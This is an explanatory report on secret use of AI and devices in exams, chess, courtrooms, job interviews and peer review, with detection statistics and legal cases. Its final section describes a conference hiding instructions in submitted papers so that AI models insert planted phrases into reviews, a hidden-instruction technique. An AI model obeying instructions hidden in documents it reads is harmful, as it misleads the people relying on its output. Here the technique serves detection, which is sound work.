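
Advance registration handles these cases best. Staff can inspect the device beforehand and tell the proctor what to expect, so the candidate doesn't have to explain a medical condition in front of the room. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires organizations that run licensing exams to make them accessible to disabled people, which makes a device ban without exceptions legally risky.

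### An alarm during the history test

The third of South Korea's emergency alerts sounded during the Korean history test and exposed 12 phones, according to 김 (2026) in *“삐~” 수능 재난문자에 49명 걸렸다*. If each of the half a million candidates lost 30 seconds of concentration, they lost about 4,200 hours in total.

Each candidate's share of that total was small. Thirty seconds is less than 2% of a 30-minute test, and nearly everyone had the same interruption, so it should barely have changed the ranking. Interrupting history was also much easier to defend than interrupting mathematics would have been, because history has fixed grade boundaries and counts for little at most universities. The first alert, ten minutes before the exam, seems to have caused little disruption. At midday officials knew of no test that had started late because of it, according to 박 (2026) in *교육부 "수능 위급재난문자 발송으로 스마트폰 미제출자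 22명 적발*.

### How far staff may search

Supervisors at the CSAT needed consent to search belongings, and privacy concerns made thermal cameras unlikely. Stan reports that officials also planned only limited use of metal detectors.

Even limited use of detectors caused trouble. According to iNews24, the candidates' group claims that a detector reacted to a student's shoe during the exam at a school in Incheon, and that a proctor took the shoe off and searched it several times while others in the room tried to work. Adulthood begins at 19 in South Korea, so nearly all the school pupils who sit the CSAT are legally minors.

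In July 2022, staff at a center in Kerala, India, made girls remove their bras before the national medical entrance exam because the metal hooks set off the detector. Police arrested several people, and the exam agency later offered the girls another sitting. An authority that buys sensitive detectors also needs rules on what staff may do when one goes off.

In *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that public school staff may search a pupil if they have reasonable grounds and the search is not excessive given the suspicion and the pupil's age and sex. In *Safford Unified School District v. Redding* (2009), it held that officials had gone too far when they searched a 13-year-old girl's underwear for ibuprofen. By that standard, checking a shoe that triggered a detector would probably be lawful, but the search in Kerala would almost certainly not be.

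### Cameras and data protection

European disputes have mostly concerned webcams in candidates' homes. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Bocconi University in Milan 200,000 euros over its remote proctoring software. The university had relied partly on students' consent, which the authority rejected because students could not freely refuse. A French administrative court suspended a distance-learning institute's use of similar software in December 2022, doubting that such close surveillance was proportionate. But a Dutch appeal court let the University of Amsterdam keep using Proctorio during the pandemic, when it had few other ways to hold exams.

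The reasoning about consent applies to searches as well as webcams. A candidate who agrees to a search because refusal means losing the exam hasn't freely consented, so a law that defines the search gives an authority a stronger basis than a signed form.

The European Union's AI Act classes software that monitors students for forbidden behavior during tests as high-risk, so it must meet requirements such as human oversight. The act also bans AI that infers emotions in education, except for medical or safety reasons, so a system that flagged nervous faces would be illegal. Brazil's data protection law gives people the right to request a review of fully automated decisions. Under all of these rules, proctors could still look at candidates' glasses in the exam hall.

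### A phone in a bag

Officials removed a 51-year-old former Buddhist monk from the 2026 CSAT before he could take it, after a disaster alert sounded on the phone in his bag. They saw no intent to cheat, but the rules required his removal, according to 서울신문's *승려 출신 50대 수능 응시생 스마트폰서 재난경보* (2026) and 이데일리's *51세 늦깎이 수능 도전했는데* (2026).

Several of the phones that the alerts exposed may have been out of their owners' reach. 김 reports that the phones rang on candidates' bodies or in bags stored in the corridor. When the count of candidates caught by the first alert stood at 22, the ministry had received no report that any of them had a device other than a phone.

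The argument for punishing possession is that use is nearly impossible to prove. A candidate who hid a phone in a restroom could claim to have forgotten it, and if that excuse worked, other cheaters would use it. But the rule could treat a phone left in a corridor bag differently from one hidden in a sock. If staff supervised access to the bags, confiscating a phone found in one and letting its owner sit the exam would lose little security.

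In South Korea, a candidate who uses a hidden device may face not only a voided score and a one-year ban but also a charge of obstructing official duties by deception, which carries up to five years in prison. The ministry filed criminal complaints against six candidates. Xinhua's *Cheating cases in S. Korea's college entrance exam surge nearly 70 pct* (2026) lists possessing smart glasses among their conduct, although the ministry had earlier described that case as use. The difference could decide whether the candidate gets a criminal record.

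Jung reports that a review committee weighs the seriousness of each case, and that the ministry promised to finish everything, including appeals, before it releases scores on December 11, 22 days after the exam. The deadline protects other candidates' rankings and lets anyone who wins an appeal apply to university with everyone else. In China, a punished candidate has 15 days to ask a higher exam body for a review, and the reviewers then have 30 days to decide. By then, universities may already have filled their places.

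### Accused and cleared

In 2021 Dartmouth's medical school in the United States accused 17 students of looking up course material during remote exams. Its evidence came from its online learning system's logs, which can record activity from a phone or laptop that nobody is using. The school dropped the charges and apologized. The accusations had looked precise because they included times and page names, as a company's chatbot records would.

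A re-test can help an innocent suspect. In 1982 the Educational Testing Service questioned the calculus scores of 14 students at Garfield High School in Los Angeles because their answers were unusually similar. Twelve took another exam, and all passed. Passing showed that they knew calculus, which the score was supposed to certify, although it couldn't prove that nobody had copied the first time.

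In South Korea, many of the accusations were made online. Wikitree reports that suspicion spread to people who had passed the tax accountant exam without any sign of cheating. Strangers attacked the youngest person to pass, a 21-year-old, and went after his girlfriend on social media. He responded by showing dozens of the books he had studied. The exam's runner-up showed his worn textbooks on YouTube and said he rarely wore glasses, according to Electronic Times.

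The top scorer in a dental school entrance test published his academic records after users decided that someone from his university couldn't have done so well after one year's preparation. He said he had prepared for six years and had scored 130.5 and 124.4 in earlier attempts before reaching 140.9, according to 박's *미트 수석 합격자 "AI 부정행위 루머 사실 아냐* (2026). This is his own account, not an official clearance, but the earlier scores are easy to check. His case shows why officials should see a candidate's full record before they treat a high mark as suspicious.

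Being cleared doesn't undo the damage, and compensation tends to be small even when the fault is clear. People who took California's failed bar exam in February 2025 agreed to settle with the proctoring company for $1.35 million, according to Law360's *$1.35M Class Deal Reached Over Botched Calif. Bar Exam*. The settlement comes to about $350 for each of the nearly 3,900 people who finished the exam, before legal fees.

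### Do severe penalties deter?

A simple model shows why detection matters so much. If a cheat gains G when nobody notices and loses L when somebody does, and p is the probability of detection, cheating stops being worthwhile when

L / G > (1 − p) / p

If proctors catch 18% of cheating, the rate Caveon measured in test centers, the loss from being caught has to be more than 4.6 times the gain from cheating to deter it. If they caught 36%, a loss of 1.8 times the gain would be enough. At 4%, the loss would have to be 24 times the gain, and few legal penalties are that large for someone who badly wants to be a doctor.

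Real people respond even less to severity than the model suggests. Nagin and Pogarsky (2003), in *An Experimental Investigation of Deterrence*, gave volunteers a chance to cheat on a trivia quiz for a cash bonus, and varied the likelihood of detection and the size of the penalty. Cheating fell when detection was more likely, but not when the penalty was harsher. A quiz bonus is a much smaller prize than a university place, but the result fits Nagin's 2013 review of research on crime, which found far more consistent evidence that certain punishment deters people than that severe punishment does.

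Romania put cameras in the rooms where students took their national school-leaving exam and threatened to punish cheats and corrupt teachers. Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut (2017), in *Fighting Corruption in Education*, found that monitoring and punishment together reduced fraud. But poorer students lost more than richer ones, which reduced their chances of reaching an elite university. Stopping AI cheating might instead favor poorer students, because hidden AI equipment costs money.

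Severe penalties can also make cheating less likely to be caught. A teacher who thinks a report could lead to a ten-year ban, like the one South Korea plans, has a reason to ignore cheating, especially if the student's family might sue. Xinhua reports that the ministry plans to raise proctors' pay and take responsibility for complaints and lawsuits against them, which should make them more willing to report cheating.

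### What weak security costs

Doing too little to stop cheating also harms honest candidates. Financial News reported that people who had prepared for national exams in good faith felt dejected and cheated after the tax accountant's confession. Going by Jia and Li's findings, losing an elite college place to a cheat could lower an honest candidate's first salary by several percent. Someone who cheats to get a fire-protection engineer's license without learning the job may also endanger people's lives.

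Weak security also caused many of the false accusations. People doubted the runner-up and the 21-year-old because a good exam result was no longer enough to show that a candidate was honest. A thorough search gives candidates better evidence against such rumors than a pile of old textbooks does. The candidates Park interviewed complained about sudden rules, but they mostly wanted better protection against cheats.

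| Measure | Cost to honest candidates | What it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses inspection, CSAT | A few seconds per check, plus worry or a new pair for some | At most one pair of smart glasses |
| Emergency alerts, CSAT | One alarm during a test, and a lost exam for forgetful people | 54 phones |
| Wi-Fi monitoring, CSAT | Very little | At most 10 devices |
| Metal detectors, CSAT | At least one alleged search during a test | No published figure |
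| Webcam supervision, Twente experiment | A camera in the home, and 1 of 24 honest students suspected | 1 of 6 cheats |
| Review of high scorers, South Korea | Suspicion of people who did well | No findings by December 4 |

Webcam supervision is the worst check, because it intrudes most and caught only one cheat. Wi-Fi monitoring burdens candidates little but found little. Glasses inspection is worth keeping despite its poor result, since it takes seconds and may deter people from wearing smart glasses, though nobody has measured that effect.

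The timing of a check affects the burden on honest candidates almost as much as the method. South Korea's ministry plans to screen candidates with metal detectors at the entrance to future exams, according to Xinhua. A candidate whose shoe sets off a detector at the door loses a few minutes before the exam, and nobody else in the room loses any time.

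## What do exams teach about detecting capable models used in secret?

Exams suggest that investigators mostly catch secret AI users who are careless or ask the model for too much. Someone who hides the device well and wants only modest help may leave no evidence except a slightly better result. Chess has faced this problem for decades and has better statistics than any exam authority, but investigators can still rarely prove from the moves alone that a player had help with just a few of them.

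### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence that a person used a model can come from the device or its signal, the person's behavior, the output, or the records of the company that runs the model.

| Evidence | Example from an exam | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | A phone rings during an emergency alert | The candidate had the means to get help | It doesn't show that the candidate used it |
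| Behavior | A candidate stares oddly at the paper | Staff have a reason to search | Nerves and some disabilities look the same |
| Output | Answers repeat a model's mistakes | A model probably supplied them | A model that makes no mistakes leaves no trace |
| Provider's records | Someone uploads a photograph of a question | What the model received and answered | The company must keep the records and share them |

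These kinds of evidence work best together. Odd behavior proves little, but staff can use it to decide whom to search, and a device found in the search can prove cheating. In the case of Han, the South Korean tax accountant candidate, investigators had only the output until he confessed.

### Why an exam hall is a good place to look

Exam authorities have advantages in detecting secret AI use that hardly anyone else has. They set the time and place, so they know when to listen for signals and which hours of a chatbot company's records to request. They know the questions, so they can compare an uploaded photograph with the paper. They can search candidates, punish them just for carrying a phone, and compare their answers with those of thousands of honest people.

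A manager who suspects an employee of secretly using a model has none of these advantages. The employee may carry a phone all day, and there is no exam paper to compare uploads with. Asking a chatbot company for everything the employee typed last year would expose a lot of private material. If Han could get through three supervised sittings, people working in offices or at home can presumably hide AI use much more easily.

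This argument is weaker for detecting AI use in written work than for detecting devices. An exam authority sees only a few hours of work, often from a stranger, whereas an employer may have years of someone's writing. Many people outside exams are also allowed to use AI, so they have no reason to hide it.

### How chess compares players with engines

Chess engines, which are programs that find strong moves, have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s, and a phone can now run one that is stronger than the world champion. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) reports that Chess.com, a playing site with about 200 million members, closes roughly 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair play rules.

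Kenneth Regan of the University at Buffalo designed the only statistical method that FIDE, the international chess federation, has approved for judging suspected cheats. It starts from how often a player chooses the move that a chess engine considers best (Regan, 2025, *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*). Players rated 1400, a modest club level, do so about 39% of the time, compared with about 61% for players rated 2800, the level of the world's best.

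Regan's system first screens every player against broad averages, which takes about an hour after the games finish. The full test takes hours per game. For each position, it estimates the probability *r* that a player of that rating would find the engine's move. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, give the formula that compares the player's record with these forecasts:

z = (M − Σr) / √(Σ r(1 − r))

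A chess player rated about 2100 should match the engine's first choice about 50 times in 100 moves, with a standard deviation of about 5. Sixty matches would give a z-score of 2, and copying the engine on every move would give a z-score of 10. Regan writes that the full test most often reduces suspicion, because the player turns out to have faced positions where the best move was easier to find than usual.

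FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) set thresholds above which the federation presumes cheating. The player then has to prove innocence.

| Situation | Threshold for z | How often an honest player exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Online, no other evidence | 4.25 | Once in almost 100,000 performances |
| In person, no other evidence | 5.00 | Once in almost 3.5 million |
| Used to support other evidence | 2.50 | About once in 160 |

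The threshold is higher for games in person because fewer people cheat there. Regan estimates that about one in 10,000 players cheats in person and up to one in 50 online. An honest player reaches a z-score of 4 about once in 31,574 performances, according to the University at Buffalo's *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*. Among 100,000 people playing in person, about three honest players would reach that score, along with at most ten cheats, so roughly a quarter of those who reach it could be innocent. Online, there could be as many as 2,000 cheats alongside those three honest players.

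Very unlikely scores do occur. In 2023, Regan's screening gave a player rated in the 1400s a raw result five standard deviations above average, though the player had scored only four points in nine games.

FIDE also treats a complaint as unfounded if it rests only on the assumption that someone is playing too well for their rating. An exam authority with a similar rule could have dismissed many of the false accusations that followed the tax accountant scandal, but also the complaints about Han, which were correct.

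### Why a few assisted moves are hard to prove

Keren measured how much a little help improves results in chess by having an engine play itself at the level of a 1500-rated human. A much stronger engine chose one or two moves per game for one side. One well-chosen move raised that side's average score from 0.51 to 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. By the standard rating formula, a player who averages 0.82 against equally rated opponents is playing about 260 points above their rating. Human players might gain less, since Keren tested only engines.

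Help on this scale has a limited effect on the z-score. Suppose a player gets help on two moves in each of ten games, and the test covers 300 moves, of which the player would be expected to match the engine on 150. The standard deviation is about 8.7. Even if the player would have missed the best move all 20 times without help, z would rise by only 2.3, below the 2.50 that FIDE requires even when there is other evidence.

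Turk and Polson point out that a total also doesn't show which positions a player got right. They propose testing whether accuracy rises as positions become harder, much as exam statistics are used to find candidates who get hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Their test updates the evidence after every game without raising the overall risk of a false accusation. In simulated matches of up to 60 games, it flagged none of 400 honest players and caught 98% of players with the heaviest assistance, typically after 14 games. It caught 46% of players with moderate assistance and almost nobody with less. These results probably overstate how well the method works, because Turk and Polson built the simulated cheating around the pattern the test looks for.

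Other players are not much better at spotting cheats. David Smerdon, a grandmaster and researcher, ran a tournament in which players could spend points to accuse each other of cheating. Their accusations were right 69% of the time, against 50% by chance, according to *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals*. An accusation therefore roughly doubled the odds that the accused player was cheating. If only one player in 10,000 cheated, an accused player would still almost certainly be innocent.

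A normal z-score doesn't prove that a player didn't cheat, either. In 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, suggested that Hans Niemann had cheated against him. Regan found that Niemann's play was within the expected range for his rating but did not exonerate him, according to Time.

Small amounts of help are also hard to detect in exams. A law graduate who would get 120 of 200 questions right alone, and gets ten more right with hidden help, scores only about 1.4 standard deviations above her expected unaided score. Chess players at least have ratings from earlier games, but someone taking a licensing exam for the first time has no comparable record of ability.

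### A limit on detecting AI text

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that the difference between AI and human writing limits how well any text detector can perform. They measured this difference by total variation distance (TV), the largest gap, for any property a text might have, between the share of AI texts that have it and the share of human texts that do. TV is 0 if the two kinds of text are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap.

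Being flagged by a detector is one such property, so a detector's sensitivity can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Averaging this limit over every possible false positive rate gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random AI text as more suspicious than a random human one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate |
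|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The last column matters most for an exam. With a TV of 0.2, even the best possible detector would miss at least 79% of AI-written essays if it wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If 1% of all essays were AI-written, at most about 18% of the flagged essays would be AI-written.

The theorem does not show how large TV is in practice. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that it may shrink as models get better at imitating people. But the formula also gives the minimum TV for a given AUROC, so if a detector's AUROC is 0.98, TV was at least 0.8 for the texts it judged. The good results of recent commercial detectors therefore suggest that unedited AI writing is still quite distinctive.

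### When more text helps

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the limit applies to a single sample. If an investigator has many independent samples from the same source, the TV between an all-human collection and an all-AI collection approaches 1. Their example is a social media account with many posts. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows roughly with 1/TV², where TV is the value for a single sample, so halving TV requires about four times as many samples.

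Suppose a feature appears in 60% of AI answers and 40% of human ones. One answer is weak evidence of AI use. But an investigator who has 100 independent answers from each person, and flags anyone with the feature in at least 55, would catch about 87% of people who used AI throughout and wrongly flag about two in 1,000 honest people.

Selective use makes detection much harder. If a person uses AI for only a tenth of the answers and the investigator doesn't know which ones, the average gap falls from 0.2 to 0.02. By the 1/TV² rule, the investigator then needs about 100 times as many answers. A few assisted chess moves are hard to detect for the same reason.

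An exam only sometimes produces enough output to detect secret use of a model. A 200-question paper can expose a weak candidate who copies everything from a model that makes distinctive mistakes. A whole class's results can also be enough to detect a problem, as at Brown University, where the scores strongly suggested outside help without showing who had used it. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) notes that longer texts also help, but the sentences of one exam essay share an author and a topic, so they aren't independent samples. The single essay in Brazil's Enem is therefore weak evidence unless the writing is very distinctive. Extra questions don't help if the model answers them exactly as a good candidate would.

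### Who gets caught

The known cases of secret AI use in exams are a biased sample. A person who wants the top score has to rely heavily on the model and gets a result that attracts attention, while someone who only wants to pass can use it less and get an ordinary mark. Suppose 1,000 people secretly use AI in licensing exams and 50 of them want a top score. If reviews of unusual marks expose 60% of those 50 but only 1% of the rest, investigators will know of about 30 people who wanted a top score and 10 who didn't. About three-quarters of the known cases would then come from 5% of the users.

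An authority that learned only from those 40 cases would conclude that cheats usually aim for high scores, and would focus on high scorers. It would then catch more high-scoring cheats, which would seem to confirm the conclusion. South Korea's review of high scorers runs this risk. The sample is also biased toward careless cheats, since most of the devices proctors noticed in exam rooms were faulty or conspicuous.

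The selection effect is probably weaker in entrance exams for popular courses, where a weak student who cheats can't settle for an ordinary score. It is probably also weaker among chess players who cheat for prize money, because they have to win games.

### Secret help in the witness box

Secret help should be even easier to notice in a courtroom, where the judge and the opposing lawyer both watch one person closely. In *UAB Business Enterprise & Anor v Oneta Limited & Ors* (2026), a High Court case about the ownership of a property company, one claimant gave evidence through an interpreter at the trial in London that January. The judge noticed that he often paused before answering, according to TechSpot. The defense lawyer said she could hear interference near him and asked him to remove his glasses.

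A witness wore smart glasses connected to his phone. After he took them off, a voice came from the phone, and its log showed a call. He blamed ChatGPT, but the judge concluded that somebody had been on the line and said his explanation "lacks any credibility", according to Legal Futures' *High Court*. On that finding, the help came from a person, though the same equipment could relay a model's answers.

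The court discovered this on the first day of the trial, according to Clyde & Co's *The risks posed by smart gadgets to the integrity of oral evidence* (2026). He was exposed when a device became audible, as in several of the exam cases. The pauses alone would have been poor evidence because working through an interpreter slows every answer.

Help a witness gets before the hearing is much harder to notice. The Court of Appeal's *R v FGD* (2026) describes a criminal trial in England in which a witness had used AI to prepare for cross-examination. The witness had documents containing 24 likely questions with suggested answers. They came to light only because the witness produced new screenshots during the trial and the judge then ordered a full download of the witness's phone. The defense doubted that AI had written the documents, but the appeal proceeded on the basis that it had.

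The appeal judges noted that human coaching normally happens in private, whereas in this case a jury could read a record of everything the AI had provided. Such records can therefore make secret help from AI easier to prove than secret help from a person, once somebody has a reason to look. The judges were also concerned about how intrusive the full download had been.

### Job interviews and peer review

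Employers who interview by video have little evidence to work with because candidates control the room and the computer. In a 2025 survey by Blind, an anonymous networking app for professionals, 20% of American workers said they had secretly used AI in job interviews, according to Built In. Fabric, a company that sells hiring software, flagged 38.5% of candidates in 19,368 interviews, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Are your job candidates using AI in video interviews?*. Neither figure is a reliable rate, because Blind's users may differ from other workers and Fabric's count could include many honest people, though how many is unknown. Unlike a list of caught candidates, the survey can include people whom no interviewer suspected.

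Peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers before publication, offers stronger evidence. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning banned AI for some reviewers, all of whom had accepted the ban. The organizers then hid an instruction in every submitted paper for AI models to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, so an honest reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by accident.

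Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) that 795 reviews by 506 people broke the ban. The conference rejected 497 papers because a reviewer responsible for the paper had broken it. Staff checked every flagged review by hand, and the organizers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. These flags are much stronger evidence than a judgment of writing style because the organizers had planted the signal they were looking for.

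The 795 flagged reviews are only a minimum. In tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, and Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only the most careless users. The flagged reviews were about 1% of all reviews, including those by people who were allowed to use AI for some tasks. The share was higher among reviewers who had agreed not to use AI, but the organizers did not publish that figure.
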